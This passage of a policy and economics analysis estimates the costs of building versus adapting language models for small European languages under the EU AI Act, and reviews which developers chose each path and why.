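Tilde won its LUMI hours in a competition, so it did not pay that bill. An hour on LUMI does less computation than an hour on an H100, so multiplying Tilde's 1.5 million LUMI hours by $2 would overstate the value of the prize. In *Register Always Matters* (2025), training a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens took 10,752 LUMI hours, with each physical chip counted as two processors. Going by the H100 runs above, a similar model would need about 1,350 H100-hours. Tilde used LUMI more efficiently, at about 67 trillion operations per second per processor, a third of the speed of those H100 runs. Renting equivalent capacity would therefore have cost it about $1 million.

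Free computing time still takes work to use. Aksenova and colleagues, who had a grant of LUMI time for MiniLingua, thank two colleagues for help setting up the cluster and a third for adapting the training library to its AMD chips. Adapters get public computing too. Sainz and colleagues, for example, ran part of their work on MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona. But a grant that covers all the computing saves a builder of Tilde's size about $1 million and a Basque-sized adaptation $80,000, so it narrows the cost gap between building and adapting, C_b − C_a, by about $920,000.

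### Staff, text and evaluation

Salaries are the next largest item. In one of its 2025 estimates, the European Commission valued an hour of work in information services at €40, which gives €80,000 for a year of 250 eight-hour days. People who can train large models earn more than the sector's average, so €100,000 a year is a reasonable round figure. The number of people needed is harder to estimate. The calculation below for a small firm assumes five person-years for building a model and one and a half for adapting one.

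Text can cost little if others have already collected it. Sainz and colleagues reused a public corpus of 4.3 million Basque documents, about 3.5 billion tokens. No public set of Basque instructions existed, so they used computing time instead of paid annotators to make one. They generated 4 million English instructions with Llama 3.1, found that 1 million worked better, and translated them with a Basque model they had trained. A builder has to clean trillions of tokens, covering every language it pools.

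Automatic tests need little computing. In *Register Always Matters*, testing 19 models at 50 points each took about 300 hours, while training them took about 204,000. Human evaluation takes more organising. For the Basque models, about 1,680 volunteers compared answers over 14 days and recorded 12,890 preferences. Prizes for activity attracted people who clicked through as fast as they could, and the organisers had to find and ban them. Both builders and adapters need this work to learn whether their model writes good Basque, so most of its cost does not affect the comparison between building and adapting.

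### Estimates for the duties on models

The Future Society, a policy non-profit, published its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* in December 2023, while negotiators were still debating the Act. It estimates that complying with the proposed duties on general-purpose models would cost 1.34 percent of total investment for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, falling to 0.07 percent at 10^26, and calls these costs negligible. The estimates are based on public data, interviews with experts at AI companies and evaluation organisations, and compliance costs in industries such as cars and medical devices.

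For a model of 10^24 FLOP, the estimate has three parts:

- internal evaluation by five extra staff for three months, at San Francisco salaries: €362,500
- evaluation by outside experts: €101,162
- technical documentation and a quality management system: €360,000

The Future Society's estimate totals about €824,000. Neither the total nor the percentage applies to someone building a model for a small language under the present law, because the estimate is for complying with Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft, which The Future Society chose as the strictest text under consideration. Article 53 of the final Act does not require outside evaluation or a quality management system, which accounts for about €330,000 of the total. Of the items priced, only documentation, at €20,000 to €30,000, has a close counterpart in Article 53, and The Future Society took that figure from the Commission's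 2021 work on high-risk systems. The estimate has no separate item for a copyright policy or a summary of training data.

The share is only 1.34 percent because the assumed investment is so large. The Future Society assumes €60.7 million for a model of 10^24 FLOP, which includes buying the chips and €41.4 million for staff, half of what OpenAI spent on its employees in 2022. A firm that rents chips and employs ten people might build a model of Tilde's size for €1.65 million, as worked out below, and the €824,000 compliance cost would be half of that. European salaries would lower the evaluation costs, but the share would stay far above 1.34 percent. If the Parliament's draft had become law with a threshold of 10^23 FLOP, the cost of complying could well have determined whether a small firm built a model.

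Article 53's actual requirements cost much less. If writing a copyright policy, putting it into practice and summarising the training data takes 60 working days, which is a guess, that work costs about €19,000 at €40 an hour. Adding the upper figure for documentation brings the total for a closed model to roughly €50,000. A builder that releases its model under a qualifying open-source licence can skip the documentation and pays about €20,000. Keeping the documents current might cost another €5,000 to €10,000 a year. Even if the copyright work and training-data summary took 180 days, the closed model's total would rise to only about €88,000.

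### Estimates for the duties on high-risk systems

Much more has been written about what high-risk systems will cost, including a long dispute over one estimate. In April 2021 the Commission published a supporting study by the think tank CEPS and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone. DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%* reports the study's best-known result, that compliance would cost 17 percent of AI investment. That figure applied to a firm that did not already meet any of the requirements.

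The study estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. Such a system consists of the written procedures a firm uses to control design, testing and record-keeping. The Commission's own impact assessment left these costs out. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said including them would be "misleading" because most companies making AI systems already had such procedures. Without these costs, the assessment's maximum was €10,000 per company, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament.

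Critics estimated much higher costs. Mueller wrote in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* (2021) that a small or medium-sized firm with a high-risk system would pay up to €400,000. CEPS replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller's €31 billion figure came from applying the 17 percent to all AI investment, although only about a tenth of systems would be high-risk. CEPS suggested that Mueller had probably reached €400,000 by adding the highest set-up cost to a year's upkeep. Axel Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, considered the assessment's hourly wage of €32 too low because AI developers and compliance staff are scarce and expensive.

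CEPS is right about the €31 billion, but compliance may cost a small language-technology firm closer to €400,000 than €10,000. According to a rebuttal quoted by the news site Tech Monitor, the higher sum is a "truly exceptional case" because most of the companies affected already fall under product safety law and have quality management systems. That is true of a medical device maker, but a firm selling software that grades Estonian school exams has probably never had to set up such a system, so it would normally face the higher cost.

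The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), written to support the Digital Omnibus, gives newer figures, many of them based on thin evidence. It repeats the 2021 assessment's figure of about €8,000 per high-risk system for documentation and providing information, and adds that costs would rise by 34 percent on average if the technical standards were not ready in time. That average comes from a survey of companies that had pledged to apply parts of the Act early. Twenty percent expected an increase of over 80 percent, 13 percent expected 50 to 80 percent, and 27 percent expected 20 to 50 percent. The rest gave no figure. Counting the first group as 80 percent, the next two at their midpoints and the rest as zero gives the Commission's 34 percent. Without the companies that gave no figure, the average would be about 57 percent.

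Only 44 companies replied to that survey, and almost half of them had more than 750 employees. A separate panel asked 106 small and medium-sized firms what they found difficult rather than what they spent. Thirty percent named uncertainty about the law's scope and rules, 18 percent named access to standards and guidance, and 12 percent named a lack of resources. For these firms, the first compliance cost may be paying a lawyer to advise whether the Act applies to them.

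| Duty | Estimated cost | When it falls due | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model documentation | €20,000–30,000 (The Future Society) | Once, then updates | Builders above 10^23 FLOP with closed models |
| Copyright policy and training summary | About €19,000 if they take 60 days | Once, then updates | Builders above 10^23 FLOP |
| System documentation and information | €8,000 (European Commission) | Treated as yearly | Builders and adapters with high-risk systems |
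| New quality management system | €193,000–330,000 (CEPS) | Once | Builders and adapters with high-risk systems |
| Upkeep of that system | €71,400 (CEPS) | Yearly | Builders and adapters with high-risk systems |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Up to €1,000 on average (European Commission) | Yearly | Any company that provides or uses AI systems |

The largest sums are in the rows that apply to both builders and adapters, but one duty on high-risk systems favours building. Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with the supplier of any model inside it, covering the information and technical help the provider needs. The exemption for suppliers of free and open-source components does not cover general-purpose models. A firm that adapts Google's Gemma for a high-risk system therefore needs an agreement with Google that it would not need if it built its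 own model. Unless Google offers standard terms, a ten-person firm in Riga is in a poor position to negotiate one.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed for small firms

The Omnibus, adopted as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026. Its most valuable change for a small builder or adapter is probably the extra time to comply. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Rules for AI inside regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

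Simplified quality management was previously open only to microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees. It is now open to all small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked companies, so a firm with exactly ten employees can use it for the first time. The savings depend on Commission guidelines about which elements a firm may simplify. Small firms may also submit technical documentation on a shorter form, and the Omnibus extended this option to somewhat larger companies. The Commission expects the form to cut the €8,000 cost by about a quarter.

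The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) projected savings of €297 million to €433 million, but lawmakers did not accept all of it. About half to three quarters of the projected savings came from ending companies' obligation to ensure that their staff understand AI. The final text softens this obligation instead, so companies must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI but need not guarantee any particular level. Providers must also still register systems they have judged not to be high-risk, though the process is simpler. The Commission had estimated that registration took two and a half hours of work, or €100.

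The Omnibus left the duties on model providers unchanged, as the law firm Cooley notes. Nearly all the relief concerns systems, so it lowers R_b and R_a together. A small firm in Vilnius may find it easier to sell a high-risk product than under the original Act, but its reasons for building or adapting the model inside that product have barely changed. Niestadt reports that the European Digital SME Alliance, a trade association, welcomed the proposal but warned that simplification alone would not reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology.

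### The rule applied to a ten-person firm

A hypothetical firm with ten employees wants a 30-billion-parameter model for the Baltic languages. It can either build one like Tilde's or adapt an existing one. The cost estimates here assume that one dollar equals one euro, since the other uncertainties are much larger.

| Item | Build | Adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Computing at $2 an hour | €1,000,000 (500,000 hours) | €80,000 (40,000 hours) |
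| Staff at €100,000 a year | €500,000 (5 person-years) | €150,000 (1.5 person-years) |
| Text and evaluation | €150,000 | €50,000 |
| Total | €1,650,000 | €280,000 |

Building costs €1.37 million more than adapting (C_b − C_a), which is more than the firm's entire wage bill for a year. If each customer pays €20,000 a year and stays for three years, the firm would need about 23 customers who would buy its own model but refuse a good adapted one to cover the difference. With a closed model, Article 53 adds €50,000 for the builder and nothing for the adapter, which raises the number to about 24.

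The outcome depends mostly on who pays for the computing and the staff.

| Case | C_b − C_a | R_b − R_a | Compliance as a share of the cost gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | €1,370,000 | €50,000 | 4% |
| Computing at $6.25 an hour | €3,325,000 | €50,000 | 2% |
| Open-source release | €1,370,000 | €20,000 | 1% |
| Free public computing | €450,000 | €50,000 | 11% |
| Free computing and grant-paid staff | €100,000 | €50,000 | 50% |
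| Parliament's 2023 draft as law | €1,370,000 | €824,000 | 60% |
| Same draft, free public computing | €450,000 | €824,000 | 183% |
| Model below 10^23 FLOP | Depends on size | €0 | 0% |

These shares are not probabilities, and turning them into a rough forecast requires an assumption about how much different firms value having their own model. If that value were spread evenly between zero and €3 million, one firm in 60 would switch from building to adapting in the base case, and more than one in four would have switched under the Parliament's draft. Most firms probably place a value near the bottom of that range, below the cost gap, so neither law would change their choice.

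When grants pay for computing and salaries, compliance makes up half of the remaining cost. But a funder that gives a project a million euros' worth of computing can add €50,000 for a copyright policy and a data summary. Many such projects also publish their models openly, which lowers the compliance cost to €20,000.

The figures leave out legal uncertainty, which does not scale with the size of the task. A builder above the threshold could be fined up to €15 million, though a fine near that maximum would be hard to justify against a small firm that made an honest mistake. If the owners estimate a 2 percent chance of a €500,000 fine, that adds €10,000 to R_b. Owners who fear ruin would add more, so regulation would affect them more than the table suggests.

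### What a separate model is worth

The other side of the rule depends on how much better a purpose-built model would be, and the comparison must now include using a foreign model without adapting it. That option has almost no development cost. If the unadapted model is good enough, the firm will neither build nor adapt one, whatever the law requires of builders.

In early 2025, unadapted open-weight models were often not good enough. Kapočiūtė-Dzikienė, Bergmanis and Pinnis (2025), in *Localizing AI*, tested models from the Llama 3, Gemma 2, Phi and NeMo families in Latvian, Lithuanian and Estonian. Gemma 2 came close to the best commercial models on some tasks, but in free writing every open-weight model made errors, such as invented or malformed words, in at least one word in 20. At that rate, a 200-word letter to a customer would contain at least ten errors, and a public office would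 need an editor to correct it before sending it. The paper focuses on such users, who cannot send confidential data to a commercial service abroad.

Those models date from 2024, so the rate should not be taken to describe what is available in 2026. More recent evidence is mixed. Gemini Flash ranks first on the Irish leaderboard, so a general commercial model can now lead in a language with very little text. Adapting open-weight models still helps, at least for Slovene, as the results for the adapted Gemma 3 show. A firm that can send its data to Google may already have little reason to train a model, but one that must run the model on its own machines still gains from adapting it.

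In the Basque experiments, training on ordinary Basque text raised accuracy by up to 12 percentage points when the model had no other Basque material to learn from. Basque speakers judged the 70-billion-parameter version competitive with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the leading commercial models when Sainz and colleagues compared them. If $80,000 of computing can bring a model that far, a firm that builds its own needs that model to be worth an extra €1.37 million compared with the adapted one.

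Some of the usual reasons for building add little to that gap, because a firm that adapts a model can also repair the tokeniser, as the Greek developers of Krikri did, and keep its customers' data in-house. Building gives a firm full knowledge of the training data and freedom from another company's licence, which a ministry or a defence contractor might pay for. It can also serve several neglected languages at once. For a single small language with too little text to train on alone, V_b − V_a may well be negative, and the firm would then adapt even if building cost no more.

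## What small-language developers have chosen, and whether regulation explains it

If the cost estimates are right, compliance costs seldom determine whether a group builds its own model or adapts a foreign one. Developers' papers and model cards provide a rough check because they record which option each group chose, when, who paid and usually why.

### Groups that built their own models

AI Sweden, the Swedish national centre for applied AI, and the research institute RISE were early builders. Ekgren, Cuba Gyllensten and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-SW3*, describe a family of models for Swedish, Norwegian, Danish and Icelandic, the largest with 40 billion parameters. They found no ready-made collection of Nordic text and compiled one, which came to about 320 billion tokens with English and program code included. Training ran for up to 372 billion tokens, so the largest model used at most

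6 × (40 × 10^9) × (372 × 10^9) = 8.9 × 10^22 FLOP,

just under the line that the European Commission drew two years later.

The Finnish company Silo AI and the University of Turku trained a model above that threshold. In *Poro 34B and the Blessing of Multilinguality* (2024), Luukkonen, Burdge and colleagues present a 34-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens of Finnish, English and code, using about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. They argue that a small language benefits from sharing a model with a larger one, so the shortage of Finnish text is a reason to mix languages rather than to give up on building a model.

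European consortia have worked on a larger scale. A group of universities and companies trained both *EuroLLM-9B* (2025) and *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) on about 4 trillion tokens, covering all 24 official EU languages and 11 others. The group says it did so because existing open models serve many European languages badly. OpenEuroLLM released its first model, Prelude, in late 2026. The consortium copied the architecture (the arrangement of layers) of Alibaba's Qwen 3 but trained the weights itself. According to the announcement, OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*, the training run used 1,024 processors of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo and about 10 trillion tokens. English, mathematics and code made up 80 percent of those tokens, leaving only a fifth for some 35 other languages.

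Tilde complained more specifically that existing models wrote bad Latvian. Bergmanis and colleagues asked two professional editors per language to mark errors in texts from three base models. In Latvian, TildeOpen made fewer than one error per 100 words, EuroLLM made three and Google's Gemma 2 made almost ten. The test covered only a few thousand words per language. It also used Gemma 2 as Google released it, but Tilde's real alternative was to adapt Gemma 2 to Latvian, and the adapted model would have made fewer errors.

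### Groups that started from a foreign model

Developers who adapt foreign models give three main reasons for doing so, and Slovene researchers stress the shortage of text. In 2024 they counted 11 billion tokens of Slovene. By 2026 the figure was about 40 billion, according to *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language*, and the team had added to its own supply by scanning old newspapers and books from the national library and thousands of university theses. The team still calls training from scratch unfeasible, since Meta used 30 trillion tokens for Llama 4. However, Tilde trained a model from scratch on pooled text from several languages, with 16.7 billion distinct tokens of Slovene.

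The second reason developers adapt existing models is the price of building new ones. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026), which describes a set of Hebrew models, says that reproducing a leading model would be very expensive. Its developers instead continued training models from Mistral, NVIDIA and Alibaba. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model with added support for Welsh, makes the same point by citing the 39.3 million processor-hours Meta needed for the Llama 3.1 family. That comparison exaggerates the cost of building a model for a small language, because nearly 31 million of those hours went into one model with 405 billion parameters. A model like Tilde's would need about half a million hours on the same type of chip.

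The third reason is that a good starting model brings abilities that could not be learned from any small-language corpus. In *BgGPT 1.0*, Alexandrov, Raychev and colleagues (2024) at INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia, adapted Gemma 2 to Bulgarian and took care to preserve its English and mathematics. *Latxa* (2024) is a Basque adaptation of Llama 2. Its developers expected the same method to produce better Basque models as stronger English ones appeared, a benefit that developers who train from scratch do not get. Basque researchers later did start again from Llama 3.1.

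Adaptation also adds less when the starting model is better. INSAIT's earlier 7-billion-parameter model, adapted from Mistral, averaged 54 on ten Bulgarian tests, 11 points more than a chat version of Mistral 7B. The 9-billion adaptation of Gemma 2 scored 6 points more than Google's version, and the 27-billion one scored 4 points more. Alexandrov and colleagues remark that worthwhile language-specific training has become more demanding because the original models are stronger. If this continues, the alternative to adapting a foreign model will increasingly be to use it unchanged.

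*Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) finds that adapting an existing model through continued pre-training offers no cost advantage over training from scratch when the model is specialised in one language. Scores on questions about a language's culture rose by about the same amount each time the computing used to train on that language doubled, and computing used on other languages did not contribute. This is a serious argument for training from scratch when a language has abundant text. The argument is weaker for Slovene or Basque, because developers run out of text long before they run out of computing they can afford, and users also want the mathematics and coding abilities that come with the foreign model.

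### Poro and SEA-LION change course

Three groups first trained their own models from scratch and later adapted existing ones. A year after Poro, the Finnish team released Poro 2, which it made by further training the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Zosa, Luoma and colleagues (2025) explain in *Continued Pretraining* that training from scratch is often prohibitively expensive and that starting from a strong existing model gives better results with a fraction of the computing. In their early experiments, a model's ability in English predicted its eventual ability in Finnish better than any other factor they examined. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, adapted to Finnish better than multilingual models with weaker English did.

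The dates make it hard to attribute Poro 2's adaptation of a Meta model to the AI Act's duties. The European Open Source AI Index's *Poro* entry dates the release to March 2025, four months before the Commission published the one-third rule, which frees nearly all adapting developers from those duties. A cautious developer in early 2025 could have feared that adapting was riskier. Featherless AI's *Poro 2 70B Base Model Overview* reports that the 70-billion model was trained on 165 billion tokens, which works out to about 7 × 10^22 FLOP. That is twice the substitute threshold that applies when the original compute is unknown, but only about 1 percent of what Meta used.

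AI Sweden made a similar turn when it adapted Llama 3 for the Nordic languages in 2024. Scores published later in *Reading the News* (2026), a paper on a model for Swedish journalism, suggest why. On a Swedish version of a four-option knowledge test, the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-SW3 answered 24 percent of questions correctly, no better than guessing, while Llama SW3 8B, a Swedish adaptation of Llama, answered 37 percent correctly. The two models differ in age and size as well as in method, but a team deciding what to do next would have seen the same gap.

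The Finnish and Swedish groups adapted existing models when they worked alone, but returned to building their own when the EU shared the cost. OpenEuroLLM's *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* lists AI Sweden, the University of Turku and Silo AI, which the American chipmaker AMD bought in August 2024, among the project's partners.

SEA-LION, a family of models for South-East Asian languages, made the same switch to foreign models outside the reach of European law. AI Singapore, the national AI programme, trained the first version from scratch in 2023, then began adapting foreign models and has changed them often. In *SEA-LION* (2025), Ng, Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 on 200 billion more tokens, and chose Gemma because it scored best on multilingual tests. According to *OpenSeal* (2026), one form of version 4 was built from Gemma 3 with about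 500 billion further tokens, and the other from Alibaba's Qwen 3 with about 100 billion. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) presents the adoption of Qwen as a break with Meta, but AI Singapore also had a version based on Google's Gemma at the time. In September 2026 it switched to NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.

Singapore could have paid for a model of Tilde's size. Tan (2025), in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, puts the programme behind SEA-LION and one other model family at 70 million Singapore dollars, while renting the computing for TildeOpen would cost one to three million US dollars. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's tokeniser needs about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as SEA-LION's earlier one, and that more training data cannot fully make up for this. AI Singapore chose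 to adapt NVIDIA's model despite this drawback, and European duties were not a factor.

### The projects side by side

The table lists 17 projects. Dates are those of the paper or model card, which often appears some months after the model. A dash marks missing information. The Lithuanian entry refers to *Open Llama2 Model for the Lithuanian Language* (2024) and the Polish one to the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), which dates its model to August 2024.

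| Project and language | Developer | Date | Starting model | Training tokens | Support | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-SW3, Nordic | Research centres | May 2023 | None | Up to 372 billion | Mostly public | No native Nordic model |
| Latxa, Basque | University | March 2024 | Llama 2 | 4.2 billion | Public | Builds on strong English models |
| Poro, Finnish | Firm and university | April 2024 | None | 1 trillion | Public supercomputer | Mixing languages offsets scarce text |
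| Lithuanian Llama 2 | Firm (Neurotechnology) | August 2024 | Llama 2 | Lithuanian part of a public web corpus | Private | Open models for Lithuanian |
| Bielik v2, Polish | Volunteers and computing centre | August 2024 | Mistral 7B | About 400 billion | Public supercomputer | Wider access to Polish models |
| BgGPT, Bulgarian | Research institute | December 2024 | Gemma 2 | Over 100 billion | Mostly public | Keeps English and mathematics |
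| SEA-LION, South-East Asian | National programme | April 2025; September 2026 | Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2; Nemotron 3 | 200 billion; up to 150 billion | Singapore government | Test scores, no need for a new model |
| Krikri, Greek | Research centre | May 2025 | Llama 3.1 | About 110 billion | Mostly public | Better Greek from a strong model |
| Poro 2, Finnish | Firm and university | June 2025 | Llama 3.1 | 165 billion | Public supercomputer | Cost, strong English |
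| EuroLLM, European | Universities and firms | June 2025; February 2026 | None | About 4 trillion each | EU | Underserved EU languages |
| Apertus, many languages | Universities | September 2025 | None | 15 trillion | Swiss public | Open and compliant model |
| MiniLingua, 13 European | University | December 2025 | None | Over 1 trillion | Public supercomputer | Small open model, balanced tokeniser |
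| Dicta-LM 3.0, Hebrew | Non-profit centre | February 2026 | Mistral, Nemotron, Qwen 3 | — | — | Cost |
| TildeOpen, 34 European | Firm | March 2026 | None | 2 trillion | EU prize and computing | Poor quality in small languages |
| GaMS, Slovene | University | October 2024; March 2026 | OPT; Gemma 3 | 140 billion (2026) | Public supercomputer, NVIDIA | Too little text |
| Jupiter-N, Welsh | Firm (Locai Labs) | April 2026 | A fully open model | — | — | Cost |
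| Prelude, European | Universities and firms | Late 2026 | None | About 10 trillion | EU | Open, compliant, multilingual models |

In five projects, a commercial firm is the lead or a main partner without a large consortium: the Lithuanian Llama 2 (Neurotechnology), Poro and Poro 2 (both Silo AI), TildeOpen (Tilde) and Jupiter-N (Locai Labs). The firms built only Poro and TildeOpen from scratch, and trained both on the public supercomputer LUMI. *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2* (2025) describes a project in which Neurotechnology paid to adapt an existing model. No firm in the table paid market prices to build a large model, which is what one would expect from the cost estimates even without the AI Act.

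The companies that supply models and chips make adaptation even easier. NVIDIA supports developers in several countries, including the Slovene team, through what it calls its Sovereign AI initiative. Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba's Qwen Powers AI Singapore's latest LLM* (2025) announces the company's support for the Qwen version of SEA-LION. Such help lowers the cost of adapting a model relative to building one, by an amount that could easily exceed the cost of a copyright policy and a data summary.

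### Timing and place

Negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, and its duties on model providers have applied since 2 August 2025. The table contains 20 releases because SEA-LION, EuroLLM and GaMS each have entries from before and after that date.

| Period | Adapted, all | Built, all | Adapted, EU | Built, EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before December 2023 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| December 2023 to 1 August 2025 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
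| Since 2 August 2025 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

After the political agreement, most releases were adaptations of existing models, as would be expected if regulation explained the choice. But good starting models also became available in the same period. Meta's Llama 2 came out in July 2023, Mistral 7B in September 2023, Gemma 2 in June 2024 and Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Before then, a Swedish or Finnish team had little worth adapting. Once the duties applied, the share of adaptations fell from 8 of 11 releases to 4 of 9, whereas the regulatory explanation would imply a rise. The later count would be 5 of 10 if it included the Swedish journalism model from *Reading the News*, which also continues the training of an existing model.

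Comparing releases by location supports the same conclusion. Four of the five releases from outside the EU are adaptations, compared with 8 of the 15 from inside it. A developer in Singapore or Israel can still fall under the Act by supplying a model in the EU, but European rules are unlikely to be its main consideration. Building a model from scratch is more common in the EU, most plausibly because the EU and its members provide free supercomputer time.

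These numbers are weak evidence. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. That probability is about 36 percent for 8 of 11 against 4 of 9. Even if all nine releases since August 2025 had been adaptations, it would have been about 22 percent, far above the 5 percent that researchers usually require. A sample this small could therefore have missed a real and fairly large shift towards adapting. The test also assumes that cases are independent and chosen at random, but these are well-documented projects, and several share a team.

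Papers also lag behind the choices they describe. Tilde won its computing time in 2024, and OpenEuroLLM began work in early 2025. Both had committed to building before the duties applied. If the duties discouraged a group from building in late 2025, the gap would appear in the releases of 2027. A firm that abandoned a plan to build would not appear in the table, because it would have no model to describe in a technical report.

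Of the five models released since August 2025 that were built rather than adapted, four (Apertus, EuroLLM-22B, TildeOpen and Prelude) used more than 10^23 FLOP and so meet the Commission's criterion. Their developers released them anyway, all with public backing. These cases rule out the claim that the duties make building a model impossible for anyone but large companies. They cannot show what an unsubsidised firm would have done under lighter rules, though Singapore's example suggests it would have adapted a foreign model.

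### Where developers mention compliance

Several developers write about regulation, mostly those who built their own models instead of adapting foreign ones. Ekgren and colleagues named data protection law, copyright and the AI Act (then still a draft) as complications in collecting Nordic text. They treated all three as part of the problem of finding data, which they discussed alongside the shortage of computing power, and went on to build their own model.

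Tilde's paper describes what compliance involved for a firm above the threshold. Bergmanis and colleagues used established datasets instead of crawling the web themselves, and relied on the compilers to have respected rights-holders' objections. They blocked listed websites, described their sources with the Act's transparency rules in mind, and tested whether the model would reproduce its training text by giving it the first half of each of 965 documents. A careful developer would do most of this anyway. Relying on the compilers is the weak part, because the Act requires the provider, not whoever assembled the data, to have a copyright policy.

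One of Tilde's precautions affects small languages more than large ones. To reduce the risk of memorised text, the firm used no document more than two and a half times, although research suggests that repetition becomes risky at three or four uses. Tilde needed to repeat its Latvian text but not its English text. Using each Latvian document four times would have turned 9.8 billion tokens into 39 billion tokens of training, instead of 23 billion. Tilde set the limit partly because of copyright and partly to keep some text for later work.

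Other developers that build their own models use compliance as a selling point. *Apertus* has the word "compliant" in its full title, and OpenEuroLLM lists compliance with EU regulation among its main aims. The Jupiter-N team adapted an existing model instead, but regulation still influenced which one it chose. It used a model whose developer had published all the training data, and it cites regulatory compliance as one reason for wanting that openness.

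Developers who adapt foreign models instead of building their own cite text, price and quality as reasons, and none of those in the table mentions the AI Act's duties. This is only weak evidence that the Act didn't influence them, since developers are unlikely to admit in a technical paper that they were avoiding a law. But the reasons they give would be enough to explain the choice, and developers in Israel and Singapore, outside the EU, give similar ones.

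### Copyright and the end of GEITje

Copyright law has already ended one adaptation. In December 2023 the Dutch developer Edwin Rijgersberg published GEITje, a model he made by training Mistral 7B on 10 billion tokens of Dutch. In early 2025 he withdrew it after a demand from BREIN, a foundation that acts for Dutch rights-holders. BREIN objected to one of his sources, the Gigacorpus, because it contained books from pirate libraries.

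By the usual formula, training GEITje took 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a two-hundredth of the AI Act's threshold for a general-purpose model. Copyright law has no such threshold. It covers one person's spare-time project as well as Google's models, and developers who adapt models as well as those who build them. The case concerned the Dutch text that Rijgersberg had added, not Mistral's training data, which Mistral has never disclosed. Rijgersberg had described his sources openly, which made the objection easy to raise. Developers who adapt a model and publish nothing about their data are harder to challenge, so this kind of enforcement can discourage the openness that the AI Act's training summaries are meant to encourage.

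Copyright has a mixed effect on the choice between building a model and adapting one. A builder may have to defend its use of far more text. An adapting developer leaves most of that risk with the original developer, but needs the material that is hardest to license, such as recent books and newspapers in the small language. Unlike most small developers, the Dutch government treated copyright as a reason to build. Since 2023 it has funded GPT-NL, a model that public research bodies are training from scratch on lawfully obtained text, with an initial budget of €13.5 million.

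European law also treats universities and firms differently. Research organisations may mine text they can lawfully access for scientific research, and rights-holders cannot opt out. Anyone else must leave out works whose owners have reserved their rights in machine-readable form. For a language with 10 billion tokens, losing the main newspapers could remove much of the best text, so a firm may have less material than a university. The Slovene team obtained almost 13 billion tokens free of copyright through an agreement with the national library, which shows how much developers depend on public institutions opening their collections.

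### Contests that require home-trained models

Some governments directly reward developers for building their own models. In August 2025 South Korea's science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI and the start-up Upstage, to compete for state-funded chips and data to develop a national model. Korean has too much text and too many customers to count as a small language, but the contest is the clearest test so far of a rule against adaptation.

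The rule proved hard to apply. In January 2026 the head of another start-up alleged that Upstage had derived its model from GLM-4.5-Air, by the Chinese company Zhipu, because some of the two models' parameters looked alike. Upstage opened its training records to outside experts, and the accuser apologised. Naver Cloud, however, had reused a component from Alibaba's Qwen, an encoder that converts images into input for the language model. Later that month the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI, and ruled that Naver's entry did not meet the independence requirement. The ministry accepted borrowed architectures but insisted that teams start from untrained weights.

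By that standard Prelude would qualify, since it has Qwen's architecture and its own weights, while Poro 2 and every SEA-LION model since 2024 would not. A contest of this kind can outweigh any compliance cost, because a developer that loses doesn't get the computing. The rule also hurts users if an adapted model writes better Korean or Latvian for the same money, because the money then goes to the worse model. The case for the rule has to rest on other benefits, such as training local engineers, knowing what is in the data, or staying independent of a supplier that might change its licence.

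The EU's support works more gently, since adapters as well as builders get time on public supercomputers.

### Rules on where a model comes from

Other rules affect which foreign models a developer can start from. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models. They recommend keeping such models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026).

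These are recommendations, and they would bind few small-language developers directly. A translation firm in Tallinn would have to avoid Qwen if it worked for a US agency, but not if it had no American customers. None of the EU adaptations in the table starts from a Chinese model. SEA-LION, which had used Qwen, moved to NVIDIA's Nemotron two months before the report, so the report did not cause the move. Subsidised American open models would probably matter more to small languages than the ban, since they would give developers better models to adapt.

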